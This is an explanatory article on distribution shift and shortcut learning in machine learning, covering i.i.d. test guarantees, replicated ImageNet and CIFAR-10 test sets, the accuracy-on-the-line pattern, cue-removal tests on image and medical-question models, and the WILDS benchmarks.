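# Distribution shift and shortcut learning: why benchmark accuracy may not carry over to new conditions

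## What a test score guarantees and what a shortcut is

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learning model was trained on and the data it is later tested or used on. For example, a model trained to find tumours in tissue slides from a few hospitals encounters this shift when another hospital uses it. One explanation for the resulting loss of accuracy is shortcut learning, in which the model learns a rule that works on the training data for reasons that may not hold elsewhere.

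A benchmark score records how a model did on one set of test data, and researchers and buyers often treat it as a forecast for other conditions. Statisticians can calculate precisely how good that forecast is as long as the conditions stay the same. Once they change, the model's performance depends largely on which rule it has learned, and the score does not show which rule that is.

### The i.i.d. guarantee

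Developers usually split their labelled examples at random into a training set, which they use to adjust the model, and a held-out test set, which they use to check it. A benchmark makes such a split public. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists a benchmark's parts as a prediction problem, a standard dataset, a scoring metric and a leaderboard. Much of the research on shift uses two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, 10,000 of them for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). ImageNet is far larger. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a yearly contest, begun in 2010, with hundreds of object categories and millions of images.

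Because the data were split at random, the test examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the training examples. Such data are called i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed. The share of test examples that a model gets wrong then estimates the share it would get wrong over the whole distribution. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, this inference is justified if the test data are independent of the model, they are i.i.d., and there are enough of them.

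On a large benchmark, the random choice of test images adds little uncertainty to a model's measured accuracy. The standard error of a proportion p on n examples is √(p(1 − p)/n). If a model classifies 83% of 10,000 test images correctly, the standard error is just under 0.4 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either way, is about ±0.7 points. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) gives an interval of at most ±1 point for a test of that size. With 500 images and the same accuracy, the interval would be ±3.3 points.

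But the interval covers only further draws from the same distribution. Recht and colleagues point out that researchers typically lack a precise definition of that distribution. Researchers instead have a collection procedure, which consists of a source of images, a time window, instructions for the annotators and many small decisions. A photograph that a user takes with a phone next year does not come from that procedure, so the interval does not cover it.

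The assumption fits language models even less well, because their test questions are usually written or gathered separately and are seldom a random sample of the training text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore treats the questions as a sample from an unseen super-population. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, similarly separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed list of questions from accuracy across the wider universe of similar ones. The second estimate needs a wider interval, but that interval accounts only for which questions were drawn from that universe, not for a move to some other kind of question. Test questions can also fail to be independent of the training data. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) describes how benchmark data leak into training corpora and inflate the scores.

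### External validity and the kinds of shift

External validity is the degree to which a result found under test conditions holds under other conditions. The term comes from experimental methodology in education and the social sciences. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), which drew on a 1957 paper by Campbell, Campbell and Stanley distinguished it from internal validity, which concerns whether the treatment made a difference in the experiment at hand. They thought the question of external validity could never be answered completely.

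Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability its makers had in mind. An inference from ImageNet to another image benchmark concerns external validity, and researchers can check it by running models on the other benchmark. An inference from ImageNet to "image classification" in general also needs an argument about what the task is. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of the ImageNet contest's scoring rule, which allows a model five guesses per image. If a picture is labelled "miniature schnauzer", a model gets full marks for guessing that breed along with a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan. It gets no marks for guessing two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, although all five are plausible for a dog sitting in a street. Testing on new images would not fix this problem, because it comes from the scoring rule.

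In machine learning, the usual threat to external validity is distribution shift. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), which presents a benchmark of shifts from real applications, describes data as a mixture of domains. A domain is a source with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one camera or one region. The proportions of the domains differ between the training data and the data a model is used on.

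Sometimes the domains in use are entirely new, as when a model trained on photographs from one set of wildlife cameras is used on photographs from cameras in other places. Researchers then usually measure average error in the new domains. In a subpopulation shift, the training data already contain every group and only the proportions change. A model that is right for 95% of cases in group A and 60% in group B has an overall accuracy of 91.5% if A makes up 90% of the data, but 77.5% if A makes up half. Because the average depends on the mix of groups and can hide poor performance in one of them, researchers commonly evaluate models under subpopulation shift by their performance on the worst-served group.

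An ordinary test set contains the information needed to foresee the effect of a subpopulation shift, if someone breaks the score down by group and each group has enough examples. But it contains no examples from a new domain. Many real cases combine both kinds of shift. In the satellite images that Koh and colleagues use, for example, the years are new to the model, while the regions are familiar but unevenly represented.

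### Rules that pass the test for the wrong reason

Whether a change of domain reduces a model's accuracy depends on the rule the model has learned. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many apparently separate failures of neural networks are symptoms of one underlying problem. Any trained network implements a decision rule, a mapping from inputs to outputs, and the paper sorts these rules into nested classes.

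Most of the possible rules a model could learn are useless. Others give the right answers on the training data, but some of these overfit, meaning they fail on new data from the same distribution. The rest also pass an i.i.d. test, which uses new data from that distribution. They include the intended rule, the one the designers wanted, which also works on out-of-distribution data, meaning data from a different distribution. Rules that pass the i.i.d. test but fail on out-of-distribution data are shortcuts.

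Geirhos and colleagues illustrated these classes with a toy example, in which they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller, so they contained fewer white pixels. At least three rules therefore classify these images perfectly: one based on shape, one on the number of white pixels and one on location. The table lists these rules alongside two worse ones.

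| Rule | Training images | I.i.d. test images | Positions randomised | Sizes randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Memorise the training images | works | fails | fails | fails |
| Go by location | works | works | fails | works |
| Count white pixels | works | works | works | fails |
| Go by shape | works | works | works | works |

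The network learned location. It did well on new images with the familiar layout, and when the researchers broke the link between position and class, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. (They ran only that test; the other entries in the table follow from the rules themselves.)

The network's design helps explain the outcome. It was fully connected, so each pixel position had its own weights, and white in the top right corner could count directly as evidence for a star. Shape is harder to extract because it depends on how pixels relate to one another, wherever the object sits. Geirhos and colleagues write that the design of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, would have prevented this shortcut.

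The network did generalise, in that it applied its rule to new images quite competently, but the rule was not the intended one. Goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal, has the same structure.

### Where shortcuts come from

Shortcuts depend on correlations in the training data. Most photographs of cows show grass, because cows live on grass, so grass predicts the label "cow" even if nobody made a mistake in collecting the pictures. Geirhos and colleagues argue that larger datasets alone don't remove such correlations. This is plausible when the extra images come from the same kind of source, because a larger sample then reproduces the correlation more faithfully. But they acknowledge that researchers have blocked particular shortcuts by modifying the training images.

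Discriminative training turns a shortcut opportunity into a decision rule because it rewards a model only for telling the classes apart. If skin texture is enough to separate elephants from cats in the training images, the network has little pressure to learn an elephant's outline, or how its texture, outline and parts go together. According to the paper, cross-entropy, the most common measure of error in training classifiers, makes this worse because a network trained with it tends to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

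It is less clear why a network learns one cue rather than another. Geirhos and colleagues say that networks always learn the easiest solution, which is close to a tautology if the only evidence that a rule was easy is that a network learned it. They make the claim more specific by tying ease to the architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation procedure. Together these make up a system's inductive bias, the assumptions that favour some solutions over others. The stars and moons example gives this limited support, since a different architecture would have removed the easy rule. Geirhos and colleagues concede that, for most networks, nobody can yet tell from the design which solutions will be favoured.

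A shortcut can also undermine construct validity and external validity together. The location-based network relied on position, so its high score did not measure shape recognition and did not carry over to new positions. Geirhos and colleagues conclude from cases like this that researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain the result just as well. This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a model has the ability. It does not show that networks lack such abilities, and they state explicitly that networks can acquire them.

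### Underspecification

The location rule, the pixel-counting rule and the shape rule all score perfectly on an i.i.d. test. Adding more test images does not distinguish them, because they give the same answer on every image that the distribution can produce. When several different rules fit the training and i.i.d. test data equally well, this is called underspecification.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many predictors with about the same expected error. If the pipeline responds only to that error, something arbitrary, such as the random seed, determines which predictor it returns. D'Amour and colleagues describe i.i.d. validation as a contract about aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution, and all of these predictors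 meet that contract.

A preference for simple rules does not solve the problem either. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives the example of a model that must recognise strings made of a block of zeros followed by an equally long block of ones. If the training set contains only two such strings, a rule that lists them can be shorter than one that checks the pattern, so a learner that favours the shortest rule that fits the data may choose the list. This preference helps on i.i.d. data, because a short rule that fits the training data has a good guarantee on its average performance, but the list cannot recognise longer strings that follow the pattern.

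Other shortcuts arise because they predict i.i.d. data more accurately than the intended rule does, a cause D'Amour and colleagues call structural. Their example is surgical ink around skin lesions that doctors judged to be cancerous. The ink reflects the doctor's judgement, which may rest on information outside the picture, so the most accurate model for such photographs has to use the ink. In deployment, the model's output would inform the diagnosis, and there would be no ink. Identically trained models should fail in the same way if structural conflict is the only cause, but underspecification allows them to fail differently. It also allows a model to follow the intended rule without losing i.i.d. accuracy.

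This division also complicates attempts to define a shortcut formally. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) observes that researchers still have no unified definition. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) proposes that a feature is spurious if it carries information about the answer that the core feature lacks during training, but carries no such information in deployment. Surgical ink fits that definition. The position of a star does not, because shape already determines the label and position adds no information, yet the network used position. The definition by Geirhos and colleagues covers both cases because it classifies a rule by which tests it fails. However, it requires someone to first say which rule was intended, and they admit that this depends on the observer. For example, nothing in the pictures of stars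 and moons makes shape the right rule and size the wrong one.

Once someone has made that choice, only data on which the candidate rules disagree can distinguish them. D'Amour and colleagues call such evaluations stress tests. An evaluator can compare scores across groups, move the whole test to a different distribution, or alter one feature of an input and see whether the output changes. Geirhos and colleagues recommend tests that have a clear shift and a well-defined intended solution, and that most current models struggle with. The last criterion makes sense for directing research, but it favors tests that models fail, so a collection of such tests can show that models take shortcuts and still be a poor guide to how often they do.

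## New test sets built to the original recipe

A simple way to check a benchmark score is to build a second test set from the same source, with the same instructions and filters, and run the same models on it. Recht and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They tried to avoid any distribution shift, so their new test sets were about the mildest change in conditions a classifier could meet. Accuracy still fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

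### Collecting the images again

CIFAR-10 is a cleaned-up subset of Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures that its makers gathered by entering about 75,000 nouns into search engines. Recht and colleagues traced the CIFAR-10 images back to their search terms because the mix of terms matters. The most common term in the airplane class, for example, is "stealth bomber". They then drew unused pictures from the 25 most common terms in each class, in the original proportions. One author played the original student annotators and picked about 9,000 candidates, and another played the original researchers and threw out doubtful ones. After removing near-duplicates, they had a set of 2,000 images, CIFAR-10.1.

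To build a new ImageNet test set, the researchers took candidate images from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that supplied the original images, and kept to a similar range of upload dates. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw grids of 48 images and selected the ones that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each candidate, and the share who selected it is called its selection frequency. The grids also included some of the original ImageNet images, so the researchers could measure old and new images in the same way. For each of the 1,000 classes, they then chose ten new images whose selection frequencies followed the distribution of the old ones. These 10,000 images make up ImageNet-V2.

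| Model | Benchmark | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best CIFAR-10 model | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| Random features (not a deep network) | CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| Best ImageNet model | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
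| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The best ImageNet model's accuracy also fell when it had five guesses per image, from 96% to 90%. The winner of the 2013 contest had scored 89% on that measure, so the drop equals roughly five years of progress. The order of the models barely changed. The top ImageNet model fell to third on the new test set, but its accuracy and the new leader's both round to 72.2%.

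### Three possible sources of the drop

Write L_S for a model's error rate on the old test set S, and L_D for its error rate over the whole distribution D behind that set. S′ and D′ are the new test set and its distribution. The difference between the two measured error rates then splits into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L_D′ − L_S′ is sampling error, and with 10,000 images it is far too small to explain a drop of 11 points. Recht and colleagues call L_S − L_D the adaptivity gap. Researchers had tuned models against the same test images for almost ten years and kept the settings that scored well, so some of the apparent progress could have been a better fit to those images. L_D − L_D′, the distribution gap, is the effect of any systematic difference between the old images and the new ones.

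A single model's scores cannot separate adaptivity from a distribution gap, but the scores of many models can. Later models have more tuning behind them. If tuning had inflated their scores, they should lose more than older models on new images, and a line fitted to new accuracy against old accuracy should have a slope below 1. Recht and colleagues found slopes above 1 on both benchmarks:

- CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7
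- ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the old ImageNet images, so the formula predicts 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7% on the new ones. The model scored 67.0%. Each extra point on the old set corresponded to about 1.11 points on the new one (95% interval 1.07 to 1.19), so progress on the old images had carried over in full.

This rules out the most worrying kind of overfitting, but not every kind. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could have lowered every model's score on the new test set by a similar number of points, which would leave the slope unchanged. A test set built by the old procedure also cannot reveal overfitting to that procedure. *Are we done with ImageNet?* kept the original images and collected new labels for them by a more careful method. Recent models' gains were substantially smaller on the new labels, which suggests that some of the progress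 consisted of learning the quirks of ImageNet's labelling.

The distribution gap remains the main suspected cause of the drop in accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 the old and new images are hard to tell apart. Recht and colleagues trained networks to distinguish the two sets, and the best was right 53.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they added half of the new images to the training data, accuracy on the other half rose from 84.9% to at most 85.4%. The old test set contained about 800 near-duplicates, mostly of training images, but these account for less than one percentage point of the drop.

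ImageNet offered a better clue. The researchers built two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates, using different rules to choose the images.

| Rule for choosing ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the old images' selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Choose among images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
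| Take the images with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The researchers checked the labels in all three sets by hand, yet average accuracy varies by about 14 points across the sets. That is as wide as the spread among nearly all the convolutional networks they tested. A benchmark score thus depends heavily on how the benchmark's images are filtered.

The table also shows that the original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment, slightly below the 0.73 of the matched set. This is puzzling because, if a low selection frequency marks a hard image, the matched set should have been no harder than the original.

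### Matching on a noisy measurement

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to the matching step. They explain the problem with two piles of coins. Every coin in pile A is rigged to land heads, and every coin in pile B is fair. To find coins in pile B that match those in pile A, someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the fair ones that land heads every time. The two groups look identical on the recorded flips, but the chosen coins are still fair, so about half of their next flips will be tails.

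Selection frequencies from ten workers are noisy in the same way. Most Flickr candidates are poorer examples of their class than ImageNet's images, which had already passed a filter. When a candidate and an ImageNet image both get eight votes out of ten, the candidate's score is more likely to be above its true selection frequency. Matching on observed votes therefore gives the new set lower true selection frequencies than ImageNet.

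Engstrom and colleagues show the size of this effect in a simplified model, where the true frequencies of the candidates follow a Beta(α, β) distribution and those of the original images follow a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution. With n workers per image, a share n/(n + α + β) of the matched set follows the original distribution, and the rest follows the distribution of the unfiltered candidates. With ten workers and α = β = 2, the unfiltered share is 4/14, or 29%. This share shrinks as the number of workers grows but never reaches zero.

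To test the explanation, Engstrom and colleagues showed both sets of images to new workers, 40 per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the ImageNet-V2 images. Both figures are higher than before, probably because the new workers were screened for reliability. Engstrom and colleagues also repeated the matching on the first study's raw data, using five workers per image instead of ten. The accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise were causing it.

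They then estimated how models would do on ImageNet-V2 if its true selection frequencies matched those of the original. Reweighting the images by the new measurements cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. The 40-worker measurements are still noisy, and correcting for that noise with a statistical model reduced the drop to 3.6 points, with an uncertainty of 1.5 points. Part of the remaining drop may also be an artefact, because the estimate ignores that some workers are stricter than others.

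The correction also lowers the slope from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09, which weakens the argument based on it. Gains on the old test set still seem to carry over about one for one, but the data are now also compatible with a slope slightly below 1, which would mean a little overfitting.

The corrected drop of 3.6 points is a better estimate than 11.7 of how much accuracy would fall on a faithful repetition of ImageNet. But the models did score 11.7 points lower on correctly labelled photographs from the same website, and Engstrom and colleagues agree that models are sensitive to selection frequency. Their correction doesn't apply to the CIFAR-10 result, because nobody matched selection frequencies for that dataset.

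### Are the new images harder for people?

If the new images are more difficult, people should also do worse on them, and the drop would be little evidence of a weakness in the models. In a small test on CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues had nine graduate students label the images that were hardest for the models, about 5% of each test set, without knowing which set an image came from. On average, the students scored 0.8 points higher on the new images. The researchers call this result preliminary, and it covers only 115 new images.

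In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) ran a larger, year-long test comparing models with five trained human labellers. Because many photographs show several things, the researchers first worked out every acceptable label for each image, and counted an answer as correct if it matched any of them. The five people then labelled 1,000 images from ImageNet and 1,000 from ImageNet-V2, shuffled together.

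Four of the labellers did slightly worse on the new images and one did slightly better, with no difference larger than 0.9 points. Accuracy fell by 5 to 8 points across all the models that Shankar and colleagues tested. ResNet-50 fell from 84.2% to 75.7%, and a far larger model trained on a billion Instagram pictures fell from 95.5% to 89.6%.

The labellers all co-wrote the study, and three had reviewed the test images more than six months earlier. But the two who had never seen the images showed the same pattern, with drops of 0.9 and 0.7 points. The result also qualifies the explanation by Engstrom and colleagues. Crowd workers select the ImageNet-V2 images less often, but people who have studied the classes label them almost as accurately as the original images, so whatever makes the new images harder affects models much more than trained people.

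Counting every valid label explains some of the original drop, and Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* that it explains much of it. They tested 315 models, allowing each as many guesses per image as the image has valid labels, and the gap between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 shrank substantially. In the relabelled ImageNet-V2 of *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), 23.85% of images have two valid labels and 24.03% have more. However, the models in the study by Shankar and colleagues lost 5 to 8 points even though any valid label counted, so multiple labels are unlikely to explain the whole drop.

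### Does the ranking hold under larger shifts?

If models usually keep their ranking under a shift, a developer can choose the one with the best benchmark score even without knowing how far that score will fall. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for this pattern across more than 3,000 trained models and a range of shifts. They plotted accuracies on a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy α with Φ⁻¹(α), the value below which a share α of a standard normal distribution lies. The scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so a step from 98% to 99% is larger on the plot than a step from 50% to 51%.

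On this scale, the points often fall almost exactly on a line. For ImageNet-V2, the line accounts for 99.6% of the variance in accuracy on the new test set across 219 models (R² = 0.996). For satellite images taken in later years than the training images, R² is 0.984. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data generally moved it along the same line.

Recht and colleagues had illustrated how such a line could arise, without claiming that theirs was the true explanation. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ, difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², and a model with skill s classifies an image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). The model's accuracy on the whole set is then Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)). On the probit scale, this accuracy is linear in s, so models' accuracies on any two such test sets fall on a line. If the new images are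 harder on average but equally varied, every model's accuracy drops by the same amount on that scale.

Their CIFAR-10 results fit it well, though. The best model lost 2.9 percentage points and the random-features model lost 12.5, but on the probit scale both dropped by about 0.45. A uniformly harder test would therefore produce the steep slope of 1.69 even if the better models had no special robustness. On ImageNet, the best model dropped by 0.36 and AlexNet by 0.31, so the better model's advantage disappears on this scale there too.

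The pattern fails badly on some shifts. In one of the datasets, models decide whether a small patch of tissue contains tumour, and the out-of-distribution slides come from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. This is an example of the underspecification D'Amour and colleagues describe. Miller and colleagues found a much weaker relation for wildlife photographs from new cameras, with an R² of 0.536 for models trained from scratch.

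Even where the line is tight, researchers must test several models on labelled data from the new conditions to locate it. They can also learn little about shortcuts from a tight line, according to Olawale Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo, whose paper *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* is the subject of Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). Salaudeen and Koyejo call a benchmark misspecified if a model can use every correlation in the training data and still do well after the shift. Shortcuts do no harm on such a benchmark, so better in-distribution accuracy brings better out-of-distribution accuracy.

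They contrast this with a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Salaudeen and Koyejo report that many image datasets in the widely used DomainBed and WILDS collections show the linear trend and are therefore misspecified.

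This is a strong objection to using those datasets to decide whether a training method prevents shortcuts, but a weaker one to using the trend as evidence about ordinary shifts. Satellite images from later years are a real change of conditions, and it is useful to know that rankings stay the same under that change, whether or not a harmful shortcut was available. But the finding does not carry over to a hospital where the tubes are missing.

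### Hidden and varied tests for language models

Researchers now check language models and the agents built on them in the same way, using test questions that developers have not seen. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) discuss a competition in which agents from 149 teams handled industrial maintenance problems. They compared the teams' public ranking with their ranking on a hidden evaluation. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.69 for the 20 teams compared on planning. Those teams scored an average of 11.3 points lower on the hidden evaluation. For the 13 teams compared on carrying out tasks, the correlation was −0.13, but with so few teams the estimate is uncertain, with an interval from −0.64 to 0.45.

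These rankings look much less stable than ImageNet's. (The ImageNet study found rankings almost unchanged, although Patel and colleagues cite it as a case of rankings breaking down.) Part of the difference comes from how widely the entrants' scores were spread. The ImageNet models ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy, so even a large change would leave most of them in order. The 20 planning teams had only eight different public scores between them, and small changes can easily reorder scores that close. Tuning to the public leaderboard may also have contributed, but we can't tell from the correlations how much.

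*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) varies individual questions instead of rebuilding a whole test. Its 544 prompts are easy for most people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. They come in families of four, each with an original question and three variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter score, which requires correct answers across repeated tries and across the variants in a family. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

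The stricter score also falls when a model's answers to the same question vary between tries, so not all of the difference can be attributed to changing the questions. A model that is right 97% of the time, with purely random errors, would get four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time, even on unchanged questions. Comparing the stricter score with a model's consistency on unchanged questions would separate the two effects.

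Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This makes the benchmark good at finding weak spots, mostly in visual perception, which accounts for 73% of the wrong answers. Models probably make fewer errors on easy everyday questions.

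## Tests that change one cue, and data from hospitals, cameras and satellites

A new test set usually differs from the old one in many ways, so researchers can't tell from a drop in accuracy which feature a model had relied on. They can find out by removing or altering a single cue and leaving everything else alone. Data from hospitals, wildlife cameras and satellites show how much accuracy models lose when conditions change in real applications, but the cause of the loss is harder to identify.

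### A classifier that recognised the hospital

In 2018, Zech and colleagues studied networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals. Geirhos and colleagues write that these networks had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for example from a metal token on the scans. Some hospitals had far more pneumonia patients than others, so knowing the hospital helped predict the diagnosis, even though it gave no information about a patient's lungs. The networks did worse on scans from new hospitals.

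Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of X-rays, and 40% of the patients at one have pneumonia but only 2% at the other. A rule that gives every scan from the first hospital the same high score and every scan from the second the same low score would rank a random pneumonia scan above a random healthy scan about 79% of the time, counting ties as half. An i.i.d. test that pools the two hospitals would therefore make the rule look fairly good, even though it would do no better than chance within either hospital.

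### Do image networks rely on texture?

In another 2018 paper, Geirhos and different co-authors claimed that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet classify objects mostly by texture, while people classify them by shape. They made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair, and recorded which of the two classes people and networks chose.

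Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the "texture" in these images also carried colour and pieces of outline. It also covered the background, so it took up more of the image than the shape did. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes of the classes, which may have nudged them towards shape. More fundamentally, a forced choice between conflicting cues shows which one determines the network's answer, but the network may still need the other to classify ordinary images.

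Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs and measured how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept. They suppressed texture by smoothing surfaces, and shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture. It kept 83% with a three-by-three grid, which breaks up the object's overall outline, but only 28% with a six-by-six grid, which also breaks up its parts. On the six-by-six grid, people kept 76% and the same network trained with a modern recipe kept 62%, so the weakness came largely from the training rather than the architecture.

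These treatments were not equally strong. By the study's measurements, the smoothing left about half of the texture, while the finer shuffle removed more than 80% of the shape information. The 80% and 28% figures therefore can't be used to compare how much each cue matters. But the shuffled pictures kept all of their texture, so a network that classified mainly by texture should have classified them much more accurately. Shuffling also adds artificial edges, which may explain some of the loss. Reliance on these cues may also differ in other fields. Burgert and colleagues found that models for satellite images relied more on texture and models for medical images relied more on colour.

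### Medical questions without the image

Researchers can test models that take both images and text by deleting the image and asking the question anyway. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this with four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks of questions about images or videos, without telling the models that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across the benchmarks and was highest on the medical ones.

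Some of the accuracy that models keep without images comes from guessing. One of the medical benchmarks consists of yes/no questions, so a model that scores 70% with images could keep 71% of that score by guessing at random. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and about 44% without, so it also kept 71% of its score. Subtracting the 20% expected from guessing from both scores lowers the share it kept to 57%, which is still a lot for a test of visual understanding.

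Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it outperformed all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The small model had an advantage because it was trained on more than half a million questions from the same source. But the result shows that the wording alone contains enough information for a top score on an i.i.d. test.

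Benchmark makers often try to remove questions that models can answer from the text alone. They tell a model that the image is missing, ask it to guess, and discard the questions it gets right. GPT-5.1 did worse under that instruction than when Asadi and colleagues left the image out without telling it, so this screening misses some of those questions.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, examined six sets of multiple-choice medical questions. Across 13 configurations of open models, accuracy averaged 62.6% with the full question, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with only the answer options. Removing the image doesn't show which part of the text helped, so the researchers then edited single cues while keeping the correct answer the same. In 306 questions the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others, and evening out the lengths lowered accuracy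 by 6.6 percentage points. Some wrong options were implausible because they contained words such as "always" or "never", and editing those options lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

An edit can also lower accuracy by making a question harder in general. To check this, Wang and colleagues looked at which options the models chose in the length experiment. The models chose the edited wrong option 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often, which suggests that they had been using the edited option's original length to rule it out.

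These effects are real but modest, even though the researchers picked questions that contained the cue. Much of the accuracy without images probably comes from the case descriptions. Some of that is legitimate, since doctors also use a patient's age and history as evidence, but it means the score does not by itself measure how well a model interprets images. Neither team claims that models ignore images, and accuracy was usually highest when the models had them.

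Building a benchmark without these cues is surprisingly hard. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image, which left about a quarter of each of three benchmarks. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the microscopy questions then fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below chance. The filter discards a model's lucky guesses along with its informed answers, so the model does unusually badly on the remaining questions and the 15.4% understates its ability. Wang and colleagues' 1,000-question subset has a similar problem because they selected questions partly for difficulty, and accuracy on it without the image is only 5.2%.

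*NeuroQA* (Abbasi, Nerrise and colleagues, 2026) balances the answers to its questions about brain scans, so that a model can gain little from knowing which answer is most common. The best general-purpose model scored 47.5%, slightly less than the 49.4% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer to each type of question. But two clinicians who viewed the scans averaged only 48.9% on a sample of 100 questions. Many of the correct answers came from computer measurements or clinical tests that nobody can read off a scan by eye, so the model's low score is weak evidence that it interprets scans less well than a person does.

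### Ten datasets from real applications

Researchers have to suspect a cue before they can test it. Koh and colleagues avoided this requirement with WILDS, whose ten datasets contain whatever changes from one hospital, camera or country to the next. The table compares ordinary models' scores in familiar and changed conditions. The last column shows whether both scores come from the same evaluation data.

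| Task | Domain | Measure | Familiar | Changed | Same data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the animal in a photograph | Camera | F1 score, averaged over species | 47.0 | 31.0 | No |
| Find tumour in a tissue patch | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% | No |
| Identify the genetic treatment of cells | Laboratory batch | Accuracy | 39.8% | 29.9% | Yes |
| Predict a molecule's test results | Molecular scaffold | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 | No |
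| Locate wheat heads in a field | Place and session | Accuracy | 63.3% | 49.6% | Yes |
| Detect toxic comments | Group mentioned | Accuracy: average, then worst group | 92.2% | 56.0% | No |
| Classify land use from satellites | Year and region | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% | Yes |
| Estimate wealth from satellites | Country, urban or rural | Correlation, worse of urban and rural | 0.60 | 0.45 | Yes |
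| Predict a review's star rating | Reviewer | Accuracy: average, then 10th-percentile reviewer | 71.9% | 53.8% | No |
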